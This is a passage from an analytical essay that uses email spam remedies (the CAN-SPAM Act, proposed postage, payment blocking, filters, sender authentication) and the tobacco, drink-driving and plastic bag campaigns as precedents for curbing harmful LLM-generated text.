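The campaign therefore made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or about $7.86 per million messages. Hiring someone to send spam cost nearly $80 per million at the time, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The eight relays handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, which suggests the whole campaign took in roughly $7,000 a day. The researchers warn against applying these rates to other campaigns, and the estimates rest on only 28 sales.

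Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, compared spammers' income with the harm they do. They estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide:

20,000,000,000 / 200,000,000 = 100

For every dollar of spam revenue, other people lost about a hundred. This is an extreme externality, because spammers do not bear the loss of recipients' time. The ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise it. It is also an average, and halving the amount of spam would not halve the cost, because companies would still need their filters.

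### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004, lets companies email strangers without asking first, provided they follow certain rules. According to the FTC, which enforces the Act, a commercial message must show accurately who sent it, have an honest subject line, disclose that it is an advertisement, give a postal address and explain how to opt out. The sender must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Each unlawful email can now cost the sender up to $53,088.

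Few spammers obeyed the CAN-SPAM Act. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites a check of about 1,100 messages six months after the Act began, in which 14.3% met the legal requirements. He also cites a second check two years later, in which 5.7% did. A filtering company quoted in InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* never found more than 7% of spam compliant, and in 2006 the share was always below 1%. The samples and tests differed, but both sources show compliance falling.

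Kigerl also analysed 2.07 million spam emails from 1998 to 2008 and found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam or on how much of it came from the United States. Compliance with two of the three rules tested did not change, and compliance with the third fell. The emails had been sent to bait addresses set up to attract spammers. A company that bought no dubious address lists and respected opt-outs would rarely have emailed those addresses, so the study could have missed an improvement among ordinary businesses.

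The FTC took a more favourable view, telling Congress in 2005 that the number of spam messages it received each day had levelled off after years of growth. Yet the security company MessageLabs found that spam rose from 60% to 80% of all email in the Act's first year. Kigerl reports both findings and notes that neither organisation tested its result for statistical significance.

Enforcement may have done more than the rules. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, compared enforcement with 5.5 million spam messages from a 15-year period and found that detention deterred spammers but fines did not, since many could afford to pay. This comparison cannot easily separate deterrence from the effects of other events in the same months, or from the drop in spam that occurs because imprisoned spammers stop sending it.

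The CAN-SPAM Act's advertising notice resembles an AI label, and spammers had an obvious reason to leave it out. Some states had already required "ADV:" at the start of the subject line, which any filter could have used to discard the message.

### Postage and puzzles

Economists and software companies proposed charging for email instead. Bill Gates suggested postage of a penny or less per message, which most people would hardly notice. At a penny each, Storm's 348 million pharmacy messages would have cost about $3.5 million to send, and they brought in only $2,732 in sales. Even a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have made the campaign unprofitable.

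Postage failed because nobody could impose it on an open system in which thousands of organisations exchange email. The first provider to refuse unstamped mail would have lost messages that its customers wanted. Someone would also have had to collect billions of tiny payments. Botnets were another problem, since a spammer who sends from a stranger's computer may be able to spend the stranger's postage too.

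AOL and Yahoo tried a limited version from 2006, in which bulk senders could pay a company called Goodmail a fraction of a cent per message for reliable delivery. The scheme was voluntary, so it never charged spammers anything. Charities and campaign groups feared that mail from senders who did not pay would be delivered less reliably. Goodmail closed in 2011.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to deter junk mail without charging senders money in "Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" (1992). The sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. With a ten-second puzzle, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. That is plenty for a person, but a newsletter with a million subscribers would need 116 days of computing for each issue. A botnet's owner would solve the puzzles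 using other people's computers and electricity. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton concluded in "'Proof-of-Work' Proves Not to Work" (2004) that a puzzle hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders from emailing as they had before.

### Cutting off the money

A spammer who sells pills needs a way to accept credit cards. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites the group's 2011 finding that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. Replacing a blocked web address takes minutes and a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks, and the old one may keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had withheld to cover refunds.

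Around 2010, brand owners began to exploit this weakness. They bought counterfeits of their own products from the advertised sites and reported the sales to Visa or Mastercard, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks over two years by making their own purchases. The table shows what happened after a network stopped using a particular merchant account.

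| Next purchase from the same network | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The share that stopped selling was barely higher than among accounts without a complaint. The campaign against counterfeit software was more effective because it pursued every network and each new account a network opened. Purchases failed permanently after 6 of 16 complaints. Two software networks kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products, so a participant in a Russian-language forum exaggerated only slightly in writing that all the software networks had closed.

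The pharmacies adapted better. Some telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove away real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders went through. Others disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin apparently failed, though that was in 2012, when few shoppers had used a cryptocurrency.

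McCoy and colleagues measured sales, so their study does not establish how much less spam people received. It does show that complaints had to be persistent, because occasional ones only made business more expensive. Attacks on resources that spammers can replace more easily have had shorter effects. In November 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, an American hosting firm that several botnets relied on. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight but recovered within months.

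### Filters and sender authentication

Mail providers meanwhile became good at keeping spam out of inboxes. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. These figures come from one campaign and aren't a basis for ranking the providers, but they are consistent with Google's later claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

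Spam filters check the wording of messages, their links, how many are sent and the record of the computer that sent them. A widely used blacklist eventually included 81% of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries. Those added after they began sending were typically listed within an hour and a half.

Sender authentication makes it harder to escape a bad reputation or exploit someone else's good one. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF) and adds a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask other providers to reject messages that fail these checks. The checks don't prove that a sender is honest, since a swindler can register a domain and authenticate its mail. But he can no longer easily send mail that appears to come from the bank's domain, and his new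 domain has no reputation.

Since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and make unsubscribing easy. CAN-SPAM had already required part of this for twenty years, but a mail provider can enforce its rules by refusing delivery. Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages.

People now see little spam mostly because of filtering. No experiment has compared the remedies, but the inbox tests found that filtering had a very large effect, while studies of the law found little or no effect, and nobody ever imposed general postage on email. Rao and Reiley also judge that spam would cost far more without private spending on anti-spam technology.

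But filters have not removed the reason to send spam. If a better filter lets through a tenth as many messages, a spammer can restore sales by sending ten times as many, and a botnet makes that cheap. Kanich and colleagues note that filters pushed spammers to send more, and they also found many small mail systems with no effective protection. As a result, spammers send a huge amount of mail that hardly anyone reads, and mail providers pay to sort it.

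### How far the comparison holds

Payment blocking works when the reader buys something by card, as on a website that sells fake nude images, but much harmful generated text doesn't lead readers to a checkout. A content farm earns its money from advertising, so the companies that place the advertisements are the nearest equivalent to the three banks. A hotel owner who posts fake reviews earns money through ordinary bookings, and no bank can tell which guests the reviews persuaded. Propagandists may get their money from a government, and the New York lawyers had no illicit income to cut off.

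Readers also disagree more about generated text than about spam. Spam has some willing readers, as Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue, and Storm's 28 buyers apparently wanted the pills. But a machine-written recipe or travel guide may be useful to a large share of the people who find it. Email handles such differences fairly well, because a filter can learn from what each user marks as junk, and users can retrieve messages from the junk folder. Platforms can similarly adapt their recommendations to each user, but when they delete a text, they remove it for everyone.

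The host's interests matter even more. A mail provider earns nothing from a spammer's sales and loses customers if their inboxes fill up, so it has a strong reason to improve its filter. A video site that shares the advertising income from filler has less reason to remove it. The email precedent therefore fits *Clarkesworld*, the curl project and the courts better than it fits YouTube, since all three want fewer LLM-generated submissions. Their mistakes are harder to correct, though, because a writer whose story is wrongly rejected can't recover it the way an email user can recover a message from the junk folder.

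One lesson from email spam that carries over well to LLM-generated content is to judge the sender's behaviour instead of trying to establish who or what wrote the words. Years before LLMs, the Storm botnet automatically varied the text of every message, and filters still caught nearly all of them. YouTube's review of whole channels and Google's rule against mass-produced pages follow the same approach, which avoids many of the errors that style detectors make.

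Prices may work better for generated text than they did for email. A magazine or shop controls who can submit text to it, so it can require a deposit or set a cap without other sites having to do the same. The price needed depends on what the text earns. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have made Storm's campaign unprofitable, but a fake review that brings in three dollars would still be profitable after a two-dollar fee.

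Generated text also costs more than ordinary spam. At the earlier price of ten dollars per million tokens, a newly generated 100-token email costs a tenth of a cent, about 127 times what a Storm message earned. A spammer would do better to have the model write one template and use ordinary software to vary it. Writing to each person individually is profitable only if the recipients are much more likely to respond or have much more to lose, so the messages that justify the expense are likely to be targeted frauds. These are also the hardest for a filter to recognise by volume.

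## Tobacco, drink-driving and plastic bags as precedents

Email filters reduced the spam people see without changing anyone's opinion of spammers. The campaigns against smoking, drink-driving and free plastic bags used various mixtures of law, price and disapproval to try to change behaviour. Behaviour changed a great deal in all three cases, but the measures overlapped, so researchers have struggled to work out how much each contributed.

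### The decline of smoking

In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked cigarettes. By 2025 the share was 9.1%, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). UW-CTRI's *Federal cigarette smoking rate dips below 10%* (2026) puts the share at 26.5% in 1992, so it fell by an average of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year both before and after 1992. Some recent quitters may have switched to e-cigarettes, which about 7% of adults use.

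ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) attributes the decline in smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and growing disapproval of smoking in public. But the American Society of Health Economists (ASHEcon) describes research as mixed on whether policies or a more general trend caused the decline.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Tobacco in Australia's *Price elasticity of demand for tobacco products* reports an average of about −0.4 in rich countries, and −0.48 in a meta-analysis of 86 studies.

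A higher tobacco tax can reduce smoking and still raise more money. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs eight dollars, including three dollars of tax, and the government adds two dollars of tax, which shops pass on in full. The price rises by 25%, so with a price elasticity of −0.4, sales fall by about 10%. The government used to collect 300 dollars on every 100 packs. It now collects five dollars on each of the remaining 90, or 450 dollars.

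Over longer periods the effect can be large. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* gives an inflation-adjusted American price of $1.75 a pack in 1993 and $6.60 in 2019. If the elasticity stayed at −0.4 throughout, consumption in 2019 would be

(6.60 / 1.75)⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.59

of what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 41%. This is only a rough guide, because most studies measure responses to much smaller price changes.

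Tobacco companies reached a similar conclusion in private. In a 1985 document quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Price and Tax*, Philip Morris acknowledged that marketing and smoking restrictions reduced sales, but said that taxation depressed them "much more severely". The company had detailed sales figures and little reason to exaggerate the threat.

Taxed sales can fall by more than smoking does, because some smokers buy smuggled cigarettes. If smuggled packs replaced three of the ten lost in the example, smoking would have fallen by only 7%. High taxes don't always lead to a large illegal market. British customs officials estimated that the illicit share of cigarettes fell from about a fifth in 2000 to about a tenth a decade later, although taxes stayed high. But in Australia, illegal sales have grown rapidly in the 2020s after steep tax rises. Smokers also have legal ways to pay less, and Cho,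 Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *The effect of tobacco tax increase on price-minimizing tobacco purchasing behaviours* that the industry's pricing and marketing encourage this.

### Warnings, smoke-free laws and lawsuits

Brazil required small text warnings on cigarette packs from 1996 and, under a 2001 law, pictures that covered the whole back of the pack. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* (Levy, de Almeida and Szklo, 2012), which drew on a review of the research and consultation with experts, assumes that a weak text warning immediately reduces the number of smokers by 1% and a strong picture warning by 4%, with further reductions later as more smokers quit. An "AI-generated" notice is weaker than either warning because it mentions no danger.

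Smoke-free laws spread in the United States after smoking had been declining for almost four decades. Restaurant bans covered less than 1% of the population before 2002 and 77% by 2014. Disapproval of smoking therefore probably helped to pass these laws, as well as growing because of them. Evidence about second-hand smoke also helped. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that it caused lung cancer in people who had never smoked, which showed that smoking indoors endangered others as well as the smoker.

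Researchers disagree about whether the bans moved smoking elsewhere. Adda and Cornaglia (2010) found that bans in restaurants and workplaces increased exposure to second-hand smoke, because people smoked more at home. Carpenter, Postolek and Warman (2011) found no significant shift of this kind in Canada.

Lawsuits took even longer to have an effect. Third Bit's essay *Regulation Works* recounts how British researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 and American manufacturers responded by funding scientists to dispute the evidence. Smokers who sued usually lost, because the companies could argue that each had chosen to take the risk. From 1994 American states tried a different argument and sued for the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, restrict marketing to minors and close the organisations they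 had used to spread doubt.

The litigation also forced the companies to publish millions of internal documents, which showed that executives had known about the risks they denied. This damaged the industry's reputation in a way a fine alone could not have. The settlement also worked partly as a tax, because manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack within days. A researcher who credits the resulting fall in smoking to litigation and then counts the price rise as a separate cause would count the same effect twice.

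When Australia banned logos and colours from cigarette packs, tobacco companies challenged the law in the country's highest court and lost in 2012. Philip Morris also moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary so it could sue Australia under an investment treaty, and lost that case in 2015. The Third Bit essay argues that lawsuits, regulation and public campaigns succeeded only in combination. That is plausible, but the essay relies on the order of events, which can't show how far smoking would have fallen with fewer measures.

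### Dividing the decline among policies

Researchers have used simulations to try to answer that question. The Brazilian model starts with the 1989 population, divided by age and sex into smokers, former smokers and people who have never smoked. Each year some people start, some quit and some relapse. The researchers ran the model once with policies frozen at their 1989 level and again with the policies Brazil adopted. Adult smoking in 2010 was 31.0% in the first run and 16.8% in the second, which is 46% lower. They then added each policy separately.

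| Policy | Reduction in smoking by 2010 if adopted alone | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices, mostly from taxes | 27.1% | 48% |
| Marketing restrictions | 7.7% | 14% |
| Smoke-free laws | 7.6% | 14% |
| Help with quitting | 5.5% | 10% |
| Health warnings | 4.4% | 8% |
| Media campaigns | 3.5% | 6% |
| Limits on sales to minors | 0.2% | Less than 1% |

The separate reductions add up to 56%, more than the combined 46%, because a smoker who has already quit over the price can't quit again over a warning. The model therefore multiplies what is left after each policy:

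0.729 × 0.923 × 0.924 × 0.945 × 0.956 × 0.965 × 0.998 ≈ 0.54

The last column of the table divides each reduction by the 56% total, so price gets 27.1 / 56, or 48%.

These shares depend heavily on the effect the researchers assumed for each policy. They took those effects mostly from studies of richer countries rather than from measurements in Brazil. The model's total matched surveys closely for 1989 to 2008, but many other combinations of effects would have produced the same total. When Levy and colleagues varied their assumptions, the combined reduction ranged from 28% to 66%. A version for Kentucky matched survey data less closely. *The Kentucky SimSmoke Tobacco Control Policy Model* predicted a 38% fall in smoking among men between 1996 and 2017, while one survey showed 21%.

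The table has no separate row for stigma. *Comparison of smoking prevalence in Canada before and after nicotine vaping* uses the same kind of model and generally treats the effects of different policies as independent. But if a smoke-free law makes smoking less acceptable, a later tax may persuade more people to quit. Levy and colleagues cite some evidence that policies reinforce one another in this way, and acknowledge that their model leaves out feedback through norms. The model therefore cannot show whether law, price and stigma work better together.

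### Drink-driving

Blood alcohol can be measured, so lawmakers could replace the vague offence of driving while drunk with that of driving above a set limit. But a limit may do little by itself. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of systematic reviews, rated the effect of blood-alcohol limits alone as uncertain. One of the three reviews it examined found no benefit unless other measures accompanied the limit, and all three had a high risk of bias.

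The evidence for roadside checks is stronger. Police set up a temporary checkpoint and test either every driver they stop (random breath testing) or only those they suspect of drinking. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* cites a review in which checkpoints reduced crashes by 17%, with an interval of 14 to 20%. The estimate fell to 14% after the reviewers corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

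Checkpoints probably work mainly by changing what drivers expect. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, an American review from the 1990s, puts the chance of arrest at between one in 300 and one in 1,000 per drunken trip. At those rates, someone who drove drunk 50 times a year would have a 5 to 15% chance of being arrested. Few drivers know these figures, but everyone who passes a checkpoint sees the police at work. Britain's experience supports the idea that expectations matter. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that casualties fell sharply after Britain introduced a limit and breath tests in 1967, and that the effect faded as drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone.

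Stricter rules for known offenders may also help. In 1988 Maine halved the blood-alcohol limit for drivers with a previous drink-driving conviction, to 0.04%. Over the next three years, night-time fatal crashes involving such drivers fell by 38% in Maine and rose by 50% in neighbouring New Hampshire and Vermont. These are small states, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Drunk driving was illegal in parts of the United States long before it was widely condemned. New York made it an offence in 1910, but for decades courts and juries often treated it leniently. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. The group drew attention to victims and campaigned for tougher laws, including a drinking age of 21, which Congress pressured states to adopt in 1984. By official estimates, the share of American traffic deaths in crashes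 involving a driver with a blood alcohol level over 0.08% fell from 48% in 1982 to about 30% in the late 1990s, and it has changed little since.

It is hard to say how much of that fall the campaign caused. Drunk-driving arrests rose from 1.3 million in 1978 to 1.9 million in 1983, so enforcement may have started to increase before the group existed. Arrests then dropped to 1.4 million by 1994 while the share of deaths kept falling. This suggests something other than the police was keeping drunk drivers off the road, although fewer drunk drivers would also mean fewer arrests. Disapproval is a good candidate, but so is the higher drinking age.

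The order of events is clearer in Britain. According to the Department for Transport, more than half of male drivers in 1979 admitted to drink-driving every week, twelve years after the legal alcohol limit was introduced. By 2014, 92% of people said they would be ashamed to be caught. The two surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that the law existed for well over a decade before most people felt bound by it. Once most drivers obeyed the law, breaking it would have carried more stigma, as the theory of laws and norms predicts.

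### Ireland's levy on plastic bags

In 2002 Ireland began charging shoppers 15 cents for each plastic bag. A minister told the Irish parliament that shops had previously given away an estimated 1.2 billion bags, or about 300 per person (Oireachtas, 2005). Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007), in *The most popular tax in Europe?*, found that bag use fell by about 90%. Administration cost about 3% of the revenue, because shops could report the levy with their existing sales-tax returns.

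Public support grew after the levy began. Anastasio and Nix, in *Plastic Bag Levy in Ireland*, describe a 1999 survey in which 40% of shoppers were unwilling to pay anything for a bag and only 8% would pay more than 7.6 cents. In 2003, 91% of people favoured the levy. Willingness to pay for a bag is not the same as support for a levy, but the difference is still large. Many shoppers reported feeling guilty when they forgot their own bags, and a press report, *Motivated by a Tax, Irish Spurn Plastic Bags* (2008), compared the stigma of carrying a plastic bag to that of wearing a fur coat.

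The day-care fine in Haifa had the opposite effect, perhaps because parents already felt obliged to be punctual, whereas few Irish shoppers had felt guilty about taking a free bag. The Irish government also spent 358,000 euros on publicity linking bags to litter and reserved the levy's revenue for environmental projects, so the levy looked less like a price for permission to litter.

The charge and the publicity began together across the whole country, leaving no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to stigma. Later changes in use suggest that price still mattered. Use rose from 21 bags per person in 2002 to 31 in 2006, and the government raised the levy to 22 cents in 2007. gov.ie's *Plastic Bags* reports sales of 8.3 million levied bags in 2022, fewer than two per person.

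### Substitutes for the banned bag

Chicago provides a cleaner test because it tried two policies in succession while nearby suburbs had neither. From 2015 it banned plastic bags thinner than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch). Several large shops responded by giving away bags just over the limit, which contained about five times as much plastic. In 2017 the city replaced the ban with a seven-cent tax on every disposable bag, plastic or paper.

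Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Skipping the Bag*, observed 24,002 shoppers in Chicago and its suburbs. Under the ban, which covered only one kind of bag, 82% of Chicago's customers still used a disposable bag. The tax was milder but covered every substitute. It cut the share of customers using a disposable bag by 33 percentage points compared with the ban, although about a quarter of the initial effect had worn off after a year.

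*Bag leakage* (Taylor, 2019) estimated that Californian bans eliminated 40 million pounds of plastic carrier bags but also led people to buy 12 million pounds more bin bags, which offset 30% of the reduction. In Northern Ireland, some shops avoided an early version of the levy by raising the price of cheap reusable bags to 20 pence. The government closed this loophole in 2022 by charging 25 pence on every new bag priced at up to five pounds. DAERA's *Northern Ireland Carrier Bag Levy Annual Statistics 2025/26* (2026) shows that shops still supplied 60.7 million bags in the latest year, 2.5% more than the year before, and 69% were the more expensive kind.

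Substitution does not cancel the benefit for litter. In *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, Papp and Oremus (2025) used records of 45,067 American clean-ups and found that bag policies reduced plastic bags' share of collected items by 25 to 47%, compared with areas that had no policy.

Rules on generated text leave similar gaps when they depend on a threshold, such as the EU code's minimum length for watermarks. Uploaders could get around a ban on "fully" generated songs by adding a few seconds of human singing. YouTube's rule against mass-produced videos is closer to Chicago's tax because it applies whichever tool made the videos.

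### How far the precedents fit generated text

| Condition for success | Tobacco | Drink-driving | Plastic bags | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people recognise the harmful item? | Yes, on sight | Yes, with a breath test | Yes, on sight | Often not; detectors estimate origin, not harm |
| Is there a point for a tax or check? | Factory, border or shop | Roadside | Shop till | Providers, platforms and advertisers, but not private copies of open-weight models |
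| How many producers are there? | A few large manufacturers | Millions of drivers | A few makers, many importers and shops | A few large providers, countless deployers |
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly smokers, also people near them | Drivers, passengers and other road users | The public, through litter | Mainly readers, editors and people falsely described |
| Is most use legitimate? | Legal, but harmful even as intended | Driving is; driving drunk is not | Yes | Much of it is |
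| How long did change take? | Sixty years so far | Decades, though checks can work quickly | Weeks for use, about a year for opinion | Four years since ChatGPT's release, outcome unknown |

Tobacco is the least suitable precedent, because tobacco policy aims to reduce all use. Every cigarette does some harm, so a tax on all of them is well targeted. *Some economics of tobacco regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes the Surgeon General's finding that more than two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, so many of the people who pay the tax share its aim. By contrast, stopping someone from using an LLM to translate a letter would protect nobody, and that person has no wish to quit.

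A tax on all generated text would also burden honest writers. In the earlier example, a fake review of 200 tokens cost ten cents and earned three dollars. The tax would have to be at least 2.90 dollars per review to make such reviews unprofitable. That is 14,500 dollars per million tokens, or 1,450 times the price assumed earlier. An honest thousand-word article would then carry a tax of almost 19 dollars. The fraudster could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model, which is much easier to obtain than smuggled cigarettes.

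The comparison with the tobacco industry's conduct is only partly convincing. Third Bit argues that technology companies deny harm and claim uncertainty as cigarette makers did. Internal documents could matter as much in lawsuits against AI providers as they did in those against tobacco companies. But some of the uncertainty is real, such as whether generated text has made falsehoods more common online.

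Drink-driving is a better match, since the law allows drinking and driving separately but punishes the dangerous combination. Professional rules can likewise permit LLMs and punish people who publish the output unchecked. A breath test measures the danger directly, quickly and with few errors. Looking up a citation is a similarly direct way to detect an invented case, whereas running an AI detector on a brief is more like asking whether the driver has been to a pub, because it tests for LLM use rather than for errors. Random checks should help most where almost nobody checks now, as with the references in scientific papers.

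The comparison with drink-driving fits careless lawyers and scientists but is a poor fit for deliberate fraud. Drunk drivers usually don't intend to hurt anyone and are present when the police stop the car, whereas fake reviewers intend to deceive and may live in another country.

Of the three precedents, Ireland's plastic bag levy applies best to bulk uploads of low-value content. Fifteen cents was enough to change shoppers' behaviour because a bag was worth little to them and they could easily bring a reusable one. Most generated songs are also worth almost nothing to the person who uploads them. A charge of 15 cents a song would cost someone with 100,000 songs 15,000 dollars, and a band with a twelve-song album 1.80 dollars. But the Irish government could point to litter that everyone saw, which helped it explain the levy, and machine-written text often goes unnoticed.

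Governments also had time to correct mistakes in the earlier campaigns, because the harmful item hardly changed. Ireland raised its plastic bag levy after five years, and Chicago replaced its plastic bag ban after less than two. Breath tests still detect the same alcohol as in 1967, but detectors trained on text from the chatbots of 2023 are already out of date.
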